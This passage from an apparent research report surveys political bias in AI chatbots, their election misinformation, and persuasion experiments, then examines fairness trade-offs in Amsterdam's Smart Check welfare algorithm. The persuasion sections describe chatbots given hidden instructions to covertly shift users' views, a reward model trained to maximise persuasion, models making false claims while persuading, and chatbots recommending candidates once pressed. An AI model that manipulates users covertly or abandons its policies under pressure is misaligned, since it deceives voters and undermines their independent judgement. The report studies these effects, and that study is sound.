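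OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real responses showed signs of political bias. That figure covers all responses, and most conversations with ChatGPT have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 200 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 2% of the political ones. Even a rate of 0.01% would mean 100,000 biased responses in every billion. A voter would learn more from the rate of bias among answers about elections.

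Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compared models' replies to paired prompts, which make matching requests from opposing political sides. A model fails if it writes three detailed paragraphs for one party's health policy and a few bullet points for the other's. Anthropic used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, with tasks ranging from persuasive essays to jokes, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade the replies.

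In Anthropic's test of even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that the newer Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 scored 95% and 96%. These scores measure equal treatment across two replies, so two equally one-sided essays could pass. Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing views in only 35% of its responses. Paired prompts also miss slant in requests that don't reveal the user's side, such as a request to summarize a housing bill. The test covered only single replies, mainly about American politics, and weighted every topic equally.

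Both companies sell the models they tested, so they had an interest in the results, and each chose its own definition, questions, judge and settings. Anthropic ran Claude with a system prompt that asked for the even-handed behaviour the test rewards, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no system prompt. Anthropic discloses this and says that such prompts can make an appreciable difference. It also published its questions and grading instructions so that others could repeat the test, and two competitors scored slightly higher than Claude, so the test wasn't crudely rigged. The subtler risk is that a company trains its model to meet its own definition of fairness and then tests the model against that same definition.

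Using a competitor's model as the judge only partly solves this. Anthropic found that GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92% of the pairs, compared with 85% agreement among human graders in a similar exercise. The two models disagreed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. Two models can also agree and both be wrong, especially if they learned from much the same text and share its leanings. A better check would be to have Democrats and Republicans grade the same pairs separately and see whether the AI judge sided with either group.

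In April 2026, Anthropic said that three outside organisations, among them the Collective Intelligence Project and the Foundation for American Innovation, were helping it review how its models handle free expression, including political conversations. Outside reviewers help most if they can choose the questions and publish results the company dislikes. Fisher and colleagues suggest replacing the single score with a "political nutrition label" that lists a model's leanings by type of issue, with separate labels for different countries and languages. This would be more useful to a city choosing a chatbot than a score of 95%, although someone would still have to decide what goes on the label.

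### What tests through a programming interface miss

Researchers usually test a model through its application programming interface (API), which lets their software send it thousands of questions, but most people use a chatbot's website or app. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) notes that these products can add moderation filters and system prompts that greatly change the output. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) makes the same point about test scores in general, and cites Wang and colleagues (2025), who found that the same question could get different answers through the API and in real users' personalised sessions.

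Web search matters most for elections. OpenAI left it out of its bias test because separate systems find and select the sources. But when Anthropic asked two Claude models about the 2026 American midterms, they searched the web for 92% and 95% of the questions. A test without search would therefore measure how these models answer without searching, which they seldom do for such questions.

Memory is harder to test, because every user's is different. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) imitates it through the API. Before each question about American elections, the researchers give the model a note that a user wouldn't see, such as that the user is a Republican, works as a college professor or distrusts the mainstream media. For comparison, one note mentions only that the user keeps a houseplant. If the houseplant changes the answers as much as the party does, the model isn't responding to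 the user's politics. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) used ChatGPT's real memory instead. The researchers opened three new accounts, gave one a Republican persona and another a Democratic one, and left the third blank. This method is closer to what users experience but much slower, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how ChatGPT chooses what to remember.

A difference between those accounts would be a failure under uniform neutrality, but it is the goal of reflective neutrality. Stray's position is mixed. He thinks everyone should get the same answer about which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to, but he would show flat-earth arguments mainly to people who believe them.

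Deployers can change the answers again. Anthropic says that businesses using Claude through the API don't have to follow its standards for even-handedness and can configure the model to reflect their own views. An election office that builds a chatbot on Claude therefore can't rely on Anthropic's 95% figure and needs to test the finished chatbot with its own instructions, documents and search settings.

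## What chatbots tell voters and how far it moves them

A chatbot's slant can affect an election only if voters ask it about the election, and survey estimates of how many do vary widely. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by the Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton University, cites two American surveys. The Pew Research Center found that 8% of adults had used AI for election information, while the National Conference on Citizenship and the Carter Center found that 40% had.

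The Princeton group attributes the gap to how the pollsters worded their questions. Someone who once checked their polling place with ChatGPT would say yes if asked whether they had ever looked up election information with AI, but might not mention AI when asked where they get their election news. People also differ over what counts as using AI. About 65% of Americans say they at least sometimes see AI-written summaries in their search results, and some of them have presumably read about a candidate that way without thinking of it as asking a chatbot.

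Election questions are a tiny part of what people do with chatbots. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, about five weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%, or roughly 25 conversations. These figures are compatible with either survey, because surveys count people and Anthropic counted conversations. Someone who asks about the election in two of their 300 conversations a year counts fully in a survey, but those two are less than 1% of their conversations.

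Younger people are more open to asking AI for voting advice. In a Dutch survey reported by the research programme AlgoSoc, 17.2% of people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to do so, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and over.

### The Dutch voting-advice test

Eight days before the Dutch general election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, warned voters not to ask chatbots which party to choose. It had compared four chatbots with StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established websites that ask voters about 30 policy questions and show which parties are closest to their answers (*AP warns*, 2025). The chatbots were ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Le Chat, from the French company Mistral (Euronews, *Can you rely on AI chatbots for voting advice?*, 2025).

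The regulator's staff invented voters, each with views typical of one party's supporters, and had the chatbots match them to parties. Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) reports that there were 1,500 of these voters and that the chatbots had to name the three best matches for each, but Euronews reports 200 voters for each party in parliament, which would total more than 1,500.

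In over 56% of cases, the chatbots' first choice was either the PVV, Geert Wilders's anti-Islam party, or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and social democrats. For one chatbot, the figure was over 80%. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) puts the PVV's share at 30% and the alliance's at 25%. Fifteen parties had won seats at the previous election. If the invented voters had been split equally among them, a chatbot that matched every voter correctly would have put one of these two first about 13% of the time. The chatbots almost never put the Christian Democrats (CDA) or the farmers' party BBB first, even when an invented voter's views exactly matched that party's.

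StemWijzer and Kieskompas aren't perfectly neutral, since somebody has to choose their questions. But that doesn't justify a chatbot recommending another party to an invented voter who holds exactly the CDA's views, because the CDA is the right answer for that voter whichever website one trusts.

Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, told Euronews that one party on the left and one on the right had "sucked up all the votes" on their sides. He suggested that a model picks whichever party seems a safe choice for each end of the spectrum and can fail to tell similar parties apart. Forecasts had both parties winning the most seats, so they probably appeared often in the text the models learned from or found online. Frequent appearance in that text can't be the whole explanation, because the chatbots also recommended JA21, a fairly young right-wing party with less media coverage, surprisingly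 often.

The regulator blamed the way chatbots work and, according to Particle News' *Dutch regulator warns voters off AI chatbots*, did not see intentional partisan manipulation. The results support this view. If the slant reflected the developers' politics, three American companies and a French one would all have to favour both the anti-Islam right and the green left, which want opposite things. The slant is still open to objection because it took recommendations away from the centre and the smaller parties. A CDA supporter whom a chatbot sends to the PVV has received bad advice, even if nobody intended it.

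The developers did choose to let their chatbots name a party at all. Van der Burgt pointed out that chatbots already refuse some requests, such as for help making improvised weapons, and the regulator asked companies to block voting advice too. It also thinks systems that give such advice should meet the European Union's requirements for high-risk AI. A developer that allows these answers has given helpfulness more weight than the risk of misdirecting a voter, even if nobody at the company put it that way.

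The party a chatbot recommends can also depend on how much the voter says. IO+'s *AI knows who you should vote for* describes a test in which 47 employees of BNR, a Dutch news broadcaster, asked four chatbots to name one party for someone who wanted the Netherlands to do well. ChatGPT named D66, a progressive liberal party, in three-quarters of cases. In the regulator's test, which gave the chatbots a voter's views, D66 came first much less often than the two leading parties. The BNR result looks more like the kind of political default that questionnaires measure, while the regulator's result looks more like poor matching of voters to parties. A developer could fix either problem without fixing the other.

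A chatbot can avoid giving bad advice without refusing to answer. Two projects give voters information and leave the choice of party to them. Before Germany's election in February 2025, Michel Schimpf and a team of researchers launched Wahl.Chat, which answers questions about parties from their manifestos and tells the user when a manifesto doesn't cover a question. Schimpf told Euronews that the team instructed it to attribute claims to the party instead of presenting them as facts, though he accepts that a determined user can still push it towards a biased answer. At Tilburg University, Naomi Kamoen helped develop a more limited chatbot that explains difficult terms to Dutch voters, using only answers that researchers wrote.

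### An audit of people's own accounts

The Dutch regulator's invented voters had no history with the chatbots. To find out what real users see, the Princeton researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races in 2026. Between 31 October and 3 November, the last days of the midterm campaign, a browser extension sent political questions through each participant's own account. The questions covered the candidates' positions, the Trump administration, local election news and whom to vote for. Participants told the researchers which party they supported, but the researchers didn't tell ChatGPT.

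The extension asked each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. It repeated each setting because ChatGPT's answers to the same question usually differ somewhat, even if memory has no effect. Two AI models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans) without knowing which answers had used memory. To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers took the average gap between answers with and without it and subtracted the average gap between two answers with the same setting. For example, if those gaps were 0.9 and 0.8 points, the effect would be 0.1 points.

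The real effect was about that size, at 0.12 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread around their average). Memory also moved answers towards the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations on average. This shift is small. If the scores follow a bell curve, it moves an average answer only to the 54th percentile of the answers without memory.

The Algorithms+Elections Project published two examples in which the answer shifted much more than average. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got a neutral answer with memory off. With memory on, the answer scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about prescription drug costs got an answer that scored −1.5 with memory off and 0 with it on. Both answers moved towards the user's party, which made the Republican's more balanced and the Democrat's less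 so. If a model leans left by default, a feature that adapts answers to the user will tend to correct the lean for Republicans and increase it for Democrats.

The judges found outright recommendations in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about whom to vote for, both with memory on. Memory made no substantial difference to the tone of the answers or the sources they cited, so the researchers think the slant came from what the answers emphasised. A user would have trouble noticing this without seeing the answer someone else got.

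These results are preliminary, and the researchers say the numbers may change. People who agree to install a research extension may not be typical users. The AI judges could also be biased, although comparing answers to the same question should cancel out much of that bias. Even with memory off, ChatGPT often still has access to a user's full name and rough location, so the comparison may understate how much it adapts.

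Whatever the final figures, OpenAI's politics would be a poor explanation for this pattern, because a company that wanted to help the Democrats would not design a feature that moves the answers Republicans get to the right. OpenAI built memory to make ChatGPT's answers fit the person asking, and the slant seems to be a side effect.

### Wrong deadlines and partisan sources

Several tests in the autumn of 2026 checked whether chatbots gave voters correct information. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for the American broadcaster NPR that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong and recommending candidates. The Dewey Square Group, a consultancy, tested seven AI products for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises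 the results. In October, 13.9% of the products' answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong. In 5.9% of answers, the errors could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day.

Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude was wrong or out of date about one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. In Michigan's 4th congressional district, Claude gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had reported that Claude models scored about 95% on its test of political even-handedness. A high score on such a test is little evidence of accuracy, because a chatbot can treat both parties alike and still give supporters of both a registration deadline that is too late.

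NPR also tried five chatbots itself and, by pushing them, got four to list candidates to vote for. ChatGPT almost never recommended anyone in the Princeton audit, but those researchers sent fixed questions and recorded the reply without pushing further. Chatbots with a policy of not recommending candidates may follow it in their first answer but break it when a user insists.

The Washington Post asked six chatbots to write voter guides for addresses in every US county. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, found frequent errors in more than 3,000 guides. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that didn't exist, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. In 48% of cases, the chatbots failed to say which congressional district an address was in. Many errors came from websites that appeared to have used AI to produce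 their pages. OpenAI and Anthropic had arranged for trusted organisations to supply their chatbots with election information, but this didn't prevent the mistakes.

The sources chatbots cite can slant their answers as well as introduce errors. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, checked 168 election answers from seven chatbots for citations of partisan websites that look like local newspapers. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the answers cited at least one such site, and only one answer said that a site was partisan. The two researchers who described the audit in Politico magazine wrote that voters were getting partisan talking points "in the guise of neutral news summaries" (quoted in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?*, 2026).

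NewsGuard sells labels for news sources, so it has an interest in showing that chatbots need them. A chatbot can also cite a partisan site for a candidate's age or the date of a debate without repeating the site's politics. When it does repeat them, the values come from whoever pays for the website, not from the developer or the training data. But the developer decides which sites to trust for search and whether to tell users who owns them.

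### Chatbots with orders to persuade

In the largest experiments on whether chatbots can change political views, researchers explicitly instructed the chatbots to change them. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports one set of these experiments, run before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The American experiment had 2,306 participants (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). Each participant said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then chatted with a model randomly assigned to argue for one of them. The model had instructions to be respectful and factual, and participants knew it would try to persuade them.

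Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that three rounds of messages raised support for the candidate the model supported by about two to three points on a 100-point scale. The effect was strongest among people who had opposed the candidate, and about a third of it remained a month later. They put the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

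Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were that day. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often people chose a candidate when the chatbot had argued for that candidate rather than the rival.

| Election | Candidate the chatbot supported | Difference in stated vote |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | Kamala Harris | 3.1 |
| United States, 2024 | Donald Trump | 2.2 |
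| Canada, 2025 | Mark Carney | 8.4 |
| Canada, 2025 | Pierre Poilievre | 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 (first round) | Rafał Trzaskowski | 9.5 |
| Poland, 2025 (first round) | Karol Nawrocki | 6.3 |

These figures overstate the effect of a single chatbot, because each one combines how far one chatbot moved people towards a candidate with how far the other moved people away. Comparing people's answers before and after the chat gives smaller gains, of 2.1 points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump. The American effects were probably smaller because few voters in late 2024 had anything left to learn about Trump. In a separate experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, about which fewer people had strong views, the effect was more than ten points on the 100-point scale.

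The chats also raised Americans' stated likelihood of voting when the model supported their candidate, by about 2.4 points for Harris supporters and 2.6 points for Trump supporters. Neither model significantly changed the other side's intention to vote.

Citing facts made the chatbots much more persuasive. When the researchers told the Canadian chatbot to avoid facts and evidence, its gain for Poilievre fell from 7.2 points to 2.5. But some of the claims were false, and in all three countries the models made more inaccurate claims when arguing for the candidate on the right. The researchers gave both sides the same instruction to be truthful, so a neutral procedure produced unequal results. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the models' knowledge is uneven. The models may also have repeated false claims that the candidates had made.

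*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examined what makes a chatbot persuasive. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Participants could leave after two exchanges and still get paid, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges, or about nine minutes.

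Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Post-training could make a bigger difference. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version in a direct comparison, although the two were thought to be the same size. OpenAI presumably didn't set out to make GPT-4o better at changing people's politics, so a developer can increase a model's political influence without trying.

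To make chatbots more persuasive, the researchers also trained a second model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the second model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open model with eight billion parameters from about six points to nine, matching the older GPT-4o. A campaign or a foreign government could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without a leading developer's help or permission.

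Tailoring arguments to the individual added only about 0.4 points. The most persuasive simple instruction was to give a lot of facts and evidence, which produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a chatbot told only to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

Accuracy fell as the number of claims rose. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims don't seem to be what persuaded people, because telling one model to make things up produced more of them but no significant gain in persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that a chatbot with every advantage they tested would move people by 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5 points. Nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

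Newer models are still persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared leading models with real campaign advertisements and concluded that AI can be a powerful alternative to such ads.

### Slant that nobody announced

A chatbot that argues openly for a candidate is more like a campaign volunteer than a slanted adviser. To judge the effect of embedded values, we need to know whether people also change their views when a model only leans one way and nobody has told them it does.

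*Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of 935 registered American voters, run while Joe Biden was still the presumptive Democratic candidate. Most participants discussed Biden's and Donald Trump's policies with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4 for five exchanges, while 240 wrote down their thoughts about politics instead. All three models favoured Biden, though they hadn't been asked to persuade anyone.

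Participants divided 100 points between the candidates before and after the chat. Biden's average rose from 50.8 to 52.4, while his lead in votes rose from 0.7% to 4.6%. The second result sounds much larger because the researchers counted someone who moved from 50 points for Biden to 51 as changing from undecided to a Biden vote. Compared with the group that only wrote, the effect was between 1.5 and 2.3 points, depending on the model.

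Models that leaned more strongly didn't always have more effect. Llama 3 favoured Biden the most, but it moved Trump's supporters by less than one point, while GPT-4, which favoured him the least, moved them by more than three. Some Trump supporters complained about the models' obvious bias and came away liking Biden less. Potter and colleagues couldn't tell which aspect of the conversations changed people's minds. It might have been the models' lean or accurate information that happened to help Biden.

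In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) controlled the slant directly by adding hidden text to participants' messages so that GPT-3.5 answered as a liberal, a conservative or neither. A deployer could do much the same with a system prompt. The 299 participants, half Democrats and half Republicans, knew only that they would talk to an AI model. In one task, they asked it about little-known subjects such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. In the other, they played a mayor and divided money between education, welfare, public safety and veterans, with the model's advice.

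Many participants moved towards the model's side, even when it went against their own party. Democrats who used the conservative model cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal model gave education 5 points more and public safety 6.6 less. The slanted models mostly used the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but stressed different things, such as safety or fairness. About 54% of the people with a slanted model recognised that it was biased, and they moved about as much as those who didn't. The experiment was too small to show that noticing the bias makes no difference, but telling users about a slant may not be enough to protect them from it.

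These slants were strong, and few people had firm views on the subjects. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared models with and without an instruction to argue for one side of a policy issue. Models given the instruction moved people by more than 10 percentage points relative to ordinary conversations. The researchers detected no effect from models without it, and they could rule out an effect as large as the smallest they had decided in advance would matter.

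This appears to contradict Potter and colleagues' result, but the experiments used different models, and one was about two candidates while the other was about policies. A lean towards a candidate may be easier for a user to act on. Aldahoul and colleagues registered their experiment's design beforehand and set a threshold for a meaningful effect, so their result deserves more weight. It suggests that the mild default slants audits find in ordinary models change people's opinions in one conversation much less than slants produced by deliberate instruction.

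### Persuasion in ordinary use

All these experiments paid people to discuss politics. Outside an experiment, voters can ignore a chatbot, ask it about something else or later hear the opposite from a friend. Hackenburg and colleagues call this a "critical bottleneck", because people are least likely to seek out the long, fact-filled conversations that persuade them most.

As a rough calculation, suppose every American adult who uses AI for election information talked to a chatbot as persuasive as the pro-Harris one, which gained her 2.1 points. If these people made up 8% of voters, her share of the national vote would rise by about 0.17 points. If they made up 40%, it would rise by about 0.84. After a month, when about a third of the effect remained, the gains would be about 0.06 and 0.28 points. These estimates are generous because most people who ask about an election don't spend three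 rounds of messages on arguments for one candidate.

Velez and colleagues tested persuasion in conditions much closer to ordinary use. They built a chatbot with web search, voice and a phone app, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks in August and September 2026, one group used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fit naturally into the conversation. The other two groups used the ordinary version, and at the end one of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

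Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, barely distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. When opinion was treated as a yes-or-no vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the secret persuasion moved it by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21.

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the first group's conversations, and 40% of the group never saw it mentioned. It came up even that often only with prompting. After five weeks, when only a third of the group had seen a mention, the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page.

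Rarity explains only part of the difference. Being in the first group raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations on those people, still a fifth of the open conversation's effect. The secret arguments were shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, against 212 in the open one. Their effect may also have worn off. It was 0.099 among people who had an opening for the subject in the day before the final survey, but the researchers warn against treating that comparison as causal.

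The first group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them than the control group did. They were less willing to recommend it or keep using it, although they didn't use it any less during the study. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company trying to steer its users secretly would have to choose between having little effect and getting caught.

That is the best evidence so far on ordinary use, and it weakens the case that a hidden instruction could easily swing an election. Some features of the study should have made persuasion easier than in real life. The researchers chose a subject on which few Americans have fixed opinions, and they paid people to have at least ten conversations a week. They expect smaller effects on a more polarised issue or in a prominent election. They also think that people who raise politics with a chatbot tend to be the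 most engaged and the hardest to persuade, though Aldahoul and colleagues found no difference in persuasion between people with more and less interest in politics.

Other features of the study may have made persuasion harder. The participants had used the chatbot for only a month beforehand and knew they were in a study that might show them persuasive material. The researchers deliberately kept the instructions restrained and changed only the system prompt, whereas a developer could train the model itself to persuade, as Hackenburg and colleagues did. The study covered only one policy. A model that leaned left or right on everything would have many more chances to influence its users, though outside auditors would also have more chances to detect the lean.

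The experiment also did not cover slanted sources. Velez and colleagues describe a growing worry about "generative engine optimization", which means writing web pages so that chatbots will find and repeat them. A campaign that did this well could change what a chatbot tells voters about a candidate without the developer or deployer changing any instructions.

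## Value choices in systems that screen citizens for public services

Someone who applies for welfare can't opt out of a risk score the way a voter can ignore a chatbot's advice, and may never learn that the score exists. Amsterdam's Smart Check is an unusually well-documented attempt to build a fair scoring system. The city developed and deployed the system itself, so it couldn't hold a contractor responsible for the values in it.

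### What Smart Check looked for

When an Amsterdam resident applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and applicants may have to wait for money in the meantime. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, an AI system, to take over the caseworker's first screening. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of the cases it investigated. Officials expected the system to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 residents from debt collection.

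The welfare department made the first value judgement when it decided to look for people who might receive too much. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied, a question that later improvements to the model could not settle.

Smart Check predicted whether an application was "worth investigating", a category that included paperwork mistakes as well as fraud. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, so what counted as worth investigating depended on the conclusions of city employees who had never thought of themselves as designing software. The city admitted that this labelling was open to subjective interpretation, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Sennay Ghebreab, a University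 of Amsterdam researcher whose lab the city consulted, warned that if caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, a model trained on their records could wrongly learn that the group's members commit more fraud.

The development team chose 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, previous applications for benefits and number of addresses on file. It left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. Counting an earlier benefit claim towards someone's risk is a value judgement too, because that person may simply have been poor before. The team also chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that lets staff see how much each input raised or lowered a score.

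The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56 for further investigation, but it couldn't reject anyone. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, one employee checked whether a flagged case really deserved investigation, another investigated it, and a third made the decision. These steps protected applicants from automatic refusal, but they could still be investigated because of their score.

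### The benefit recipients' objections

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council did not. The council, a body of up to 15 residents and representatives of interest groups, including benefit recipients, advised the city on welfare. City staff presented Smart Check to the council in the autumn of 2021. It remained unconvinced after two more meetings, and in March 2022 it told the city to stop the project.

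The project history on the city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, records the council's reasons. Council members thought it discriminatory to treat year of birth as a sign of fraud. They also considered it disproportionate to process so much personal data when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. And they objected to the city using algorithms on its citizens without transparency or democratic control.

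The team removed age and some other inputs and continued with the project. This addressed the complaint about the model's contents, but the other complaints were about whether the city should score applicants at all. By then, officials had been working on the project for more than two years. The elected city council had not been able to settle that question either, because officials told it about Smart Check only in March 2023, shortly before the pilot. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, felt that the council was "being informed" rather than asked.

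Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts that the Participation Council would ever have approved Smart Check, because he thinks its members were too emotional about the benefits system. He may be right about the outcome, but people who object to being scored at all will naturally reject every version of a scoring system, and this doesn't make their objection less reasonable. The city abolished the council in January 2024. In its official decision, it gave the reason that the council was not working properly and did not mention Smart Check (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024).

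### Testing and correcting the model

In May 2022 the team ran the first model on 11 months of recent applications. Human experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The city had to decide how to measure bias before it could judge whether the model was biased. Lighthouse Reports compares the first model's treatment of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures.

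| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positives as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positives as a share of people who had done nothing wrong | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False positives as a share of people flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first three measures, but Dutch applicants did worse on the last because flags against them were more likely to be mistaken. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch applicants in this data deserved investigation. Those shares are far higher than among ordinary applicants, and they depend on the judgement of human investigators, who may have been biased.

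City officials chose the second measure. They argued that an unnecessary investigation harms people, so each group should bear an equal share of that harm. They considered the last measure too narrowly focused on the model's efficiency. Their choice is defensible, but an applicant who had filled in every form correctly would prefer the third measure, the chance of being flagged despite having done nothing wrong. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% worse off than Dutch applicants on the city's measure and 70% worse off on the third.

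Even on the city's measure, the model wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities almost twice as often as people with Western ones, and it was 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

The team tried to fix the bias by reweighting the training data, so that some past cases counted more than others. Among applications that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with Western nationalities and less to those from people with non-Western ones. Among applications with nothing wrong, it did the opposite. This weakened the link the model learned between problems and non-Western nationality, or anything that tended to go with it. The city had to choose between treating the two groups' files equally during training and getting more equal effects, and it chose more equal effects.

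In testing, the correction gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same share of false positives, and in an internal test the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the team had corrected only for nationality. Men were still more likely than women to be false positives, and full-time parents' existing disadvantage relative to other applicants grew. Prioritizing nationality was the team's choice, though an understandable one in a country with a recent scandal over migrants and benefits.

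De Zwart objected that equal results for large groups could hide unequal results for smaller ones, such as migrant women, or migrant women in particular postcodes. Five yes-or-no characteristics divide 3,400 cases into 32 groups averaging about 106 cases each. Ten characteristics produce 1,024 groups of about three, far too few to test for bias, so someone has to decide which groups matter enough to check.

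### Why fairness measures conflict

Reweighting narrowed the gap in false positives between nationalities but widened the gap in how often a flag was wrong. More careful programming would not have removed the conflict between these two measures. Suppose a city receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, and 200 are wrongful in group A and 100 in group B. In each group, the system catches 60% of the wrongful applications, and half of the applications it flags are wrongful.

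| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful applications | 200 | 100 |
| Wrongful applications caught | 120 (60%) | 60 (60%) |
| Honest applicants flagged | 120 | 60 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 50% | 50% |
| Share of the whole group flagged | 24% | 12% |
| Share of honest applicants flagged | 120 of 800 (15%) | 60 of 900 (6.7%) |

An official could call this system fair because it catches the same share of wrongful applications in both groups, and a flagged application is equally likely to be wrongful in either group. But an honest applicant in group A is more than twice as likely to face an investigation as one in group B, only because a larger share of the other people in group A sent in wrongful applications.

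The same thing happens with other numbers. Let b be the share of a group's applications that are wrongful, t the share of those that the system catches, and w the share of flags that are wrong. The system catches bt of the whole group. These cases make up 1 − w of all flags, so the honest people it flags amount to bt × w/(1 − w). Dividing by the honest share of the group, 1 − b, gives

share of honest applicants flagged = b/(1 − b) × w/(1 − w) × t

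If dishonesty is more common in one of two groups, a system that catches the same share of dishonest applicants in both, and whose flags are wrong equally often in both, must flag a different share of honest applicants in each. The only exceptions are a system that never flags an honest applicant and one that never catches a dishonest one.

The city could equalise the share of honest people investigated in each group, shown in the last row of the table, but only by giving something up. It could flag more honest people in group B until 15% of them were investigated too, which would burden 75 more people and help nobody in group A. Or it could apply a stricter cut-off to group A. Two applicants with identical scores would then be treated differently because of their group, and the system would catch a smaller share of group A's wrongful applications. If half the flags still had to be correct,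 it could catch only about 27% of them, compared with 60% in group B.

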